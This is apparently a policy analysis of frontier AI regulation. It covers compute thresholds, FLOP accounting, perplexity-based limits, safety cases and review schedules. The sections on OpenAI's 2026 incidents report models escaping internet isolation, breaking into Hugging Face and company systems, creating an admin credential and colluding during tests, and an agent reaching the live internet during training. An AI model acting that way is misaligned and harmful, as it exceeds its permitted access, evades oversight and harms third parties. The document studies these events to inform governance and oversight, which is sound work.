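Three updates follow in 2030. The first is a fine-tuning run of 10²² FLOP that makes Heron's answers shorter. This change is too minor to need a new transparency report, and in Europe the company only has to keep its documents up to date.

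The second update uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL and makes Heron much better at finding software flaws. California and New York probably require new reports when the updated model goes on sale, if the company accepts that the change is substantial. The EU still treats Heron as one model and expects a revised risk assessment but no second notice. Under SB 1047, the updated model would have been a derivative because the update used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the duties before training wouldn't have applied again.

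The third update uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company keeps it for its own researchers. No transparency report is due, because no third party gets the model. The company gives California and New York at most a paragraph about it in the next summary of internal risks. European rules may cover this version better than they would a new internal model, because the guidelines treat it as a continuation of a model already on the market. SB 1047 would have counted it as a new covered model and required the full set of safeguards before training began.

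## Setting a threshold that selects the runs to check

A compute threshold shortens an inspector's list of runs by using a number that the developer can estimate in advance. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could complete about a million experiments of 10²² FLOP in a year, but no more than 109 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If checks begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, a small office could therefore work through the list. Some runs on the list will be harmless, and some dangerous ones will be missing from it. How many of each depends on where the drafter sets the threshold, what computing work counts towards it, and how often someone updates it.

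### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best measure for this first sort. Developers that use more compute tend to get models that predict text better, a measured relationship called a scaling law, and better prediction tends to bring greater abilities. The developer can easily calculate the amount of compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the model's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model. Small companies can't afford large runs, so the rule mostly doesn't affect them.

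Other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users, are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they come too late, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before launch. Heim and Koessler would use such measures after a model crosses the compute threshold. The company would then have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk. If a regulator does require precautions from every company over the threshold, they want it to be able to lift any that prove unnecessary.

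Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that selecting models by size gives false comfort about small ones. This is a strong objection to a law that covers only models above the threshold, but a weaker one to using a threshold to select which runs to check, provided that incident reporting and other duties also apply to models below it.

### Adding up the compute

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as

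FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and read 11 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The earlier estimate from chip-hours was between 1.5 × 10²³ and 3.4 × 10²³. An inspector can compare the two, since they come from different records, and ask questions if they disagree by more than utilisation could explain.

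Deciding which runs to include is harder. The US quarterly rule, which never took effect, would have applied its threshold to each run separately, while the EU adds up all the compute that goes into one model. Heim and Koessler quote the AI Act's preamble, which lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle.

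Heim and Koessler disagreed with the EU and recommended counting only pretraining compute. They pointed out that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much and rarely more than 14%. They added that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes constant re-measurement impractical. But they also cited estimates that later training and similar improvements can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

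RL has made this advice dated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that lawmakers had assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. For Olmo 3, the stages after pretraining took about nine days, or 19% as long as the 47 days spent on the rest of training. A developer also has records of its own RL runs, so re-measuring them is much easier than tracking thousands of outside companies.

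Even a rule that includes RL can give it too little weight if it counts only FLOP, because RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour. At 5% utilisation, an RL run performs a seventh as many FLOP as a pretraining run that uses the same chips for the same time at 35%. A rule meant to catch heavy use of RL could require developers to report chip-hours as well as FLOP.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Ai2 used 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate training data for Olmo 3, about three times the hours of all its final runs, though those ran on different hardware. The K2-Horizon team used a 32-billion-parameter model to generate 800 billion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, that took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of SmolLM3's total. If a rule ignored this work, a developer could shift some of its compute from training to generating better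 data and report a smaller model.

Whether abandoned work counts is more contestable. The preamble speaks of activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and a lawyer could read that as covering failed branches and experiments, or as covering only the work that produced the final parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours including the abandoned work. Including development would have multiplied the chip-hours for Ai2's Olmo 3 by 5.6, so the choice can matter almost as much as moving the threshold by a factor of ten.

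In an invented project, a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ for RL, 2 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data, 10²⁵ on abandoned branches and 1.8 × 10²⁶ on experiments:

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and RL | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, with synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same, with abandoned branches | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
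| The same, with experiments | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

California's wording mentions fine-tuning and RL but not generating data, so this model would probably fall below SB 53's threshold unless a court treated generating data as part of training. The most workable rule is probably to count pretraining, RL and synthetic data, and to list abandoned branches and experiments separately. Experiments mostly teach the staff something and serve several future models, so assigning them to one model would be open to dispute. If a developer keeps a checkpoint from an abandoned branch, that checkpoint should have its own total, including the training it shares with the main model.

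### Updates to a model already over the line

A cumulative total never goes down, so once a model has crossed the threshold, every later version is over it too. Suppose a model used 10²⁶ FLOP before launch, which put it over the threshold, and the developer adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL each month. Read literally, a duty to check every version over the threshold means twelve more checks a year, while a duty to check a model only when it crosses the threshold means no more.

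A drafter can avoid both by requiring a new check whenever the total has grown by, say, 25% since the last one. This model would then need checks after five months and after twelve. But a short update can greatly improve one dangerous skill without reaching that threshold, so the rule works best alongside regular tests of the model's abilities.

The Commission sets a similar threshold for outside companies that modify a model, at a third of the original training compute. This exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for a shop or a hospital, but it leaves a gap. If four companies each added 30% in turn, they would more than double the total compute, possibly without any of them becoming a provider. Requiring each company to pass on the running total would close this gap.

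### How many models a threshold selects

Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025, working from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected AI developers' total computing, assuming it would grow about 4.1 times a year. For 2025 and 2026, they allotted 40% of it to training released models, and for later years 30%. They then divided this among models of different sizes as developers had in the past, and counted the models above each threshold.

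Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest run instead. It projects how much a developer will invest in the hardware for that run, what the hardware can do and how long training will last, and then places the year's other models below that run. For 2030, it assumes a cluster worth $30 billion in the low scenario, $200 billion in the middle one and $1 trillion in the high one.

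| Forecast | Threshold | By | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% interval, while Epoch AI's come from separate scenarios. Both forecasts cover all developers together, but the numbers are still small compared with the million runs that one developer may start in a year. They are also low in some respects, because Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, as one model, and unannounced models don't appear. A regulator that wanted a fresh check for each major RL version would have a longer list.

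Kumar and Manning report that two public models were above 10²⁶ and about 30 were above 10²⁵ in April 2025. The lower threshold selected about 15 times as many models as the higher one, but in their middle forecast for 2028 it selects only twice as many, because most new frontier models will have passed both. The extra work from a lower threshold therefore shrinks over time relative to the total.

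They also tested a threshold that moves with the industry and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would select a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is convenient for an office with a fixed staff. But the threshold rises even if models with a given level of ability stay just as dangerous.

### The Claude models under 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits poorly with the forecasts. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less than that amount. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes RL, as backslashN notes, so Anthropic didn't get below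 the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

Outside counts are unreliable. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 8-bit precision, and now thinks that several of them fell below 10²⁶. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a current count of models above 10²⁶ would consist largely of such guesses and couldn't settle whether Epoch AI's figure of 30 was right. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a count based on public estimates would be too high for at least one leading developer.

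The filter does poorly on this test, but it isn't useless. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Opus 5.5 may have. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, which gives it duties as a company. But the law requires transparency reports only for individual models above the threshold, so a capable Claude model below it doesn't need one. McCandlish acknowledged that a rule based only on 10²⁶ would miss some strong models, and said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

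Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, the EU's figure. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This part of the statement is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent an argument for regulating itself more heavily than its rivals.

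Small final runs are also compatible with very large budgets. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that money pays for serving customers, but the rest could still pay for many runs below a 10²⁶ threshold.

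### The same ability for less compute

Anthropic attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, meaning improvements in how a developer designs and trains a model. An estimate from 2024, which Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about six. If an ability needs C₀ today and the yearly factor is g, then after t years it needs

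C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

For an ability that first appears in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the two estimates give:

| Years later | FLOP needed if g = 3 | FLOP needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, matching the $160 million run would cost $18 million at the slower rate of algorithmic progress or $4.5 million at the faster one, even if chips get no cheaper. The required compute drops below 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one, so Anthropic's proposed tenfold cut would make up for one to two years of progress before someone would have to lower the threshold again. Real abilities won't follow these rates exactly, since both are averages and AI now does some of the research.

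A threshold that follows the largest run moves in the wrong direction. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises 12-fold a year in effective compute. After two years, a model could be equivalent to one trained using the original algorithms and nearly 144 times the compute that first triggered a check, and still fall below the threshold. That would make sense if society had adapted to such models by then, and Heim and Koessler list better understanding and better defences as reasons to raise a threshold. But a regulator should have to show that this has happened before the threshold rises.

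Much of the algorithmic progress comes from small experiments. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute the experiments behind each one took. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 35% utilisation could do in 32 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible arithmetic, though some of those needed many chips at once. For example, the tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware with a peak rate equal to about 50 H100s.

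Barnett then asked which innovations a cap on compute would have prevented. Limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Researchers under a cap would also have found ways to use less compute, so the true effect might have been smaller. On the other hand, the papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at full scale. The sample also excludes secret methods and everything to do with RL.

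The total compute required also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of it. Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is still a hundredth of the Californian threshold.

Small experiments strongly affect the pace of AI progress, but that is a weak reason to inspect each one. Nobody could have picked out the Transformer's runs by size, and the models they produced were harmless translation programs. The danger comes later, when a developer uses the new method in a large run. A threshold that has been lowered fast enough can still select that run. A government that wanted to slow algorithmic progress itself would need a different tool.

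### Pretraining loss as a limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. To calculate the loss, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

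loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability of the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki reports that important new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%.

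*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

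Loss has an advantage over compute as a threshold because it accounts for better pretraining algorithms. If a developer halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, the limit still applies at the same loss. The developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop at the limit. It can't know the final loss exactly before the run starts, as it can with planned compute, but it can forecast the loss using scaling laws.

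Publishing loss also reveals unreleased models. OpenAI's chart included an internal model from November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reply covered three internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model was clearly ahead of Anthropic's best released model.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because each one splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one developer splits a text into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 300 with a loss of 0.70. The second model has the lower loss per token, but it predicts the text worse because its total loss is 210, compared with 200 for the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this, as long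 as both developers use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But Kaplan doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself, mainly because it does not reflect the effects of RL.

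OpenAI's own models are an example of this. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as given in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and the losses are from a Sina Finance column (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

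A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The scores are Anthropic's, but Ho and colleagues found the same order when they combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A loss limit would therefore have registered very little of OpenAI's progress during those years.

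Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for the largest developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly if a cap left companies with nothing to improve except ability at a fixed loss.

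Kaplan also expects companies to game the loss figure. With very little effort, they could adjust training to make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately. To detect subtler tricks, someone would have to read the training code and data, and even then a change might have a legitimate purpose. Compute is harder to game in this direction because using less of it generally weakens a model.

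The most worrying objection for a drafter is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model is scored, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the riskier part. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could leak to other developers or produce a sudden jump when the limit lifts. They still favour the proposal, because a slower year has value even if companies later recover some of the progress, and because a first standard would give companies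 something to amend.

Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Planned compute is known before a run starts, loss is known during pretraining, and overall ability is known only after some RL. A drafter could use each measure as soon as it is available and require a check if any of them crosses its threshold.

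Made-up thresholds of 0.89 for loss and 140 for the score would sort the four OpenAI models sensibly. GPT-4.5 would be checked because of its loss, o1 and o3 would be checked because of their scores, and GPT-4o would not be checked. The score would have to come from tests during RL as well as at the end, because staff may start using a checkpoint before training ends.

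## Checking models before they are released

Drafters can use a threshold to select which models to check, but they also have to decide when to check them. The check could come before launch, before staff start using the model for real work, or before a training or evaluation run starts. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 help compare these options, because in each, the model mainly responsible was never released to the public.

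### The July evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The models did this without being told to, while looking for answers to the test.

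A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Sol, whose ability OpenAI now uses as the cut-off for its monitoring rules, also took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, created an administrator credential in a separate test.

OpenAI began the RL runs for its new research models in May and June, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how serious the problem was. They fixed what they knew about, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion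 on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

The research model would never have had a check at launch, because OpenAI didn't plan to launch it. A check before internal deployment wouldn't have covered these runs either, because they were tests rather than real work. A check before the RL runs started would have been early enough, but reviewers would have had little to find. OpenAI discovered afterwards that, during a run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings and contacted one another without permission more and more often, and that training had reinforced some of this behaviour.

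The best opportunity came between 5 and 8 July. A review before the tests resumed would have been in time, provided that the reviewers heard what the other team had seen in May. Earlier results could also have shown them that OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. The reviewers could have asked OpenAI to remove the unsolved tasks or give the models a safe way to give up. It's far from certain that this would have worked, because OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand and trusted it.

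OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it covered only many of the company's large RL runs, not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour.

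### The September training run

On 20 September, an agent in an RL run was working on search tasks with a stored copy of the web when it reached the real internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down roughly 2.5 hours after the alert.

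A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that it expects its teams to pause an activity when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This alert seems to fall under that rule. If so, the run continued for about two hours too long.

This run had already been checked at the start, in the sense that it had a safety case, a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. This model will presumably never be checked at launch, because OpenAI has decided not to resume training it.

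| Check | July evaluation | September training run |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Never due for the research model | Never due, since OpenAI abandoned the model |
| Before internal deployment | Wouldn't cover a test | Not yet due |
| Before the RL run started | Before the behaviour developed | Took place, with one false assumption |
| Before the evaluation resumed | In time, if reviewers knew about May | Not applicable |
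| During the run | Monitoring didn't cover these tests | Alert after 12 minutes, stop 2.5 hours later |

The two incidents show that a developer can have a serious accident with a model that no launch check would ever reach. They can't be used to estimate how often a check before a run succeeds, because two incidents at one company are a small sample, and the sample leaves out runs that a reviewer blocked, which don't produce incidents.

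### What OpenAI paused

After each incident, OpenAI stopped whole groups of runs. Immediately after the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided whether each workload could resume. It also restricted access to the research model's parameters.

OpenAI's Astra model led to further pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability after internal evaluations, and was pausing internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test how the models behaved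 and whether the safeguards worked.

The September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported later that month that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

OpenAI chose what to pause mainly by what a model could do and what it could reach, as in its monitoring rules. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had already promised safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. For models at the lower "High" level, it promised only to hold back deployment until the risks were small enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical. No model had that rating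 in July, so the promise of safeguards during development didn't yet apply to any model.

### Writing a safety case before training

Other industries have used safety cases for a long time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A safety case is harder to make for a training run, because the model changes during the period the argument covers.

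OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier RL runs on 28 September, eight days after the second incident. OpenAI treats a full safety case, as rigorous as one for aviation, as something to work towards. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure, which applies to starting a run as well as continuing one:

1. The team writes a case covering how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the model will stay isolated, and how monitoring will catch problems. For the first part, people and software review the training data, and agents look for RL tasks on which a model could score well by cheating.
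2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, monitoring software raises alerts, each with a deadline. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
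5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every run that the problem affects.

The dissenting report may be the most valuable step, because it gives someone the job of finding the false assumption. In September, that would have meant asking how the team knew the model couldn't reach the internet. A drafter who copies this step should require that the dissenter come from outside the training team and have time to test the claims, since someone who only reads the document will mostly find gaps in the writing.

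Giving each leader a veto makes approval harder to obtain, but how much harder depends on whether the leaders judge independently. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are independent, the flawed case has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of approval. If all three rely on the same dissenting report, that chance could be close to 50%. Vetoes also block runs that should go ahead. If each leader independently rejects 10% of sound cases, the company loses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of those runs. Leaders who know this will probably become more reluctant to use the veto, particularly when a competitor is close.

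The automatic pause would not have stopped the run in the September incident, because it takes effect only when nobody acknowledges the alert, and an employee acknowledged that one within three minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is better here because it puts the burden on the people who want the run to continue. A legal requirement should pause the run by default and make staff justify restarting it.

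Under the guidelines, the company should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and give auditors enough access to check whether a run's safety case is valid. The leader in charge of the run should answer for that case in performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings and notify any outsiders affected. OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice when it published them.

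The guidelines apply to continuing a run as well as starting one, so they could in principle catch behaviour that develops during training, as it did before July. A drafter would need to specify when a continuing run needs a new case. Possible triggers include an increase in RL compute, a new tool, or a test result showing a new ability.

### Reviews between research, staff use and launch

In November, OpenAI described a second kind of review, for models moving from research to internal deployment or from there to launch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

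During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training can yet make a model trustworthy enough. It says strict control is needed at this stage because the models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, and nobody reads most of what they do. In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics.

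When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model leaves isolation and staff can use it with the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it does. It also replays records of past work by Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. OpenAI applies the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as it does to the public.

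OpenAI had used a similar replay before restoring access to the long-task model that it withdrew from staff earlier in 2026. It put the model back into situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitoring switched on. OpenAI found that the monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that those it missed were minor. Replays are realistic and take few resources, but they contain only situations that the company has already recorded. They can therefore miss a new kind of failure, as the existing tests did when OpenAI first approved this model for staff use.

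Before launch, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also take part for its most capable models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

These reviews check models when staff gain access, which is better than waiting for launch. But both incidents happened during the research stage, between reviews. For that stage, OpenAI relies on the safety case and on its ability to stop a run quickly. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system now pages the security team and stops the work automatically. A person can also order a halt through OpenAI's Control Room, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. The halt works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

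The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time people take to decide. That limits what a legal "kill switch" could add. Stan describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. In September, nobody at OpenAI got an alert for the first 12 minutes, and a government official would have heard later still. The order might help if a company refused to act, but it would come too late in an accident like September's.

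### Anthropic's delay and outside evaluators

Lotz reports that in its most recent delay, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

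Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. The company probably lost much less than six weeks of chip use, because it could run experiments or serve customers on the same hardware in the meantime.

A pause before pretraining is well timed to guard against theft, because there is no checkpoint to steal yet. It is less useful for catching bad behaviour, because there is no model to test. Anthropic alone made the decision, and the public learned of it from an essay by the company's chief executive. To check this account, an outsider would need to know when the company had planned to start pretraining, what it fixed during the six weeks, and who decided that the fixes were good enough.

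Embedded evaluators could answer those questions, and Amodei wants them at every frontier company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The four organisations that OpenAI invited in November work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

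An embedded evaluator who attended both the research and security teams' meetings might have connected the May observations with the incident on 5 July, though that is optimistic, since OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity and missed it. An outsider more reliably adds independence, because they can report a weak safety case even when the company's leaders want the run to proceed. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the models behaved in the July incident and published their own report, but only after the harm had happened.

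An evaluator's right to see information is different from a right to stop a run. If a drafter wants outsiders to help prevent bad decisions, rather than only report them afterwards, the rule should at least entitle outsiders to see safety cases before approval and to receive a written answer to any objection before the run starts.

### Reviewer-hours

Reviewers are scarce, so the number of runs that a rule covers matters as much as its timing. The following example uses the earlier estimate of a million runs a year at one developer, including evaluations. The other figures are invented:

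- A full review takes 80 hours. The dissenter spends 68 of them testing the safety case and writing a report, and three leaders spend four hours each. The training team's own time is extra.
- Forty runs a year are large, meaning that each uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The developer launches 20 models a year, and each launch check takes 400 hours, because a finished product has more to test.
- One full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

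Reviewing every run in full would take 80 million hours, the work of about 44,000 people. Even ten minutes per run would occupy 93 people, and a reviewer could do little more in that time than read the run's description. Reviewing only the 40 large runs would take 3,200 hours, the work of fewer than two people. If each large run needed two further reviews during training, the total would rise to 9,600 hours, or about five people.

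But reviewing only large runs would miss short evaluations like the July tests. A developer could get one approval for a class of similar runs, so that short evaluations were covered without reviewers having to read a million files. A class might contain all evaluations of models up to a given ability that use the same tools, isolation and monitoring and have no internet access. Software would check each new run against these conditions, let it start if it met them, and otherwise send it to a person.

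Suppose the million runs fall into 200 classes, one run in a thousand doesn't fit any class and needs eight hours of attention, and reviewers spend two hours on spot checks of another one in a thousand. The 40 large runs still get their own reviews. The yearly load is then:

(200 × 80) + (1,000 × 8) + (1,000 × 2) + (40 × 80) = 29,200 hours

| Rule | Reviewer-hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
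| Every run, in full | 80,000,000 | about 44,000 |
| Every run, ten minutes each | 167,000 | 93 |
| Large runs, once each | 3,200 | 2 |
| Large runs, three times each | 9,600 | 5 |
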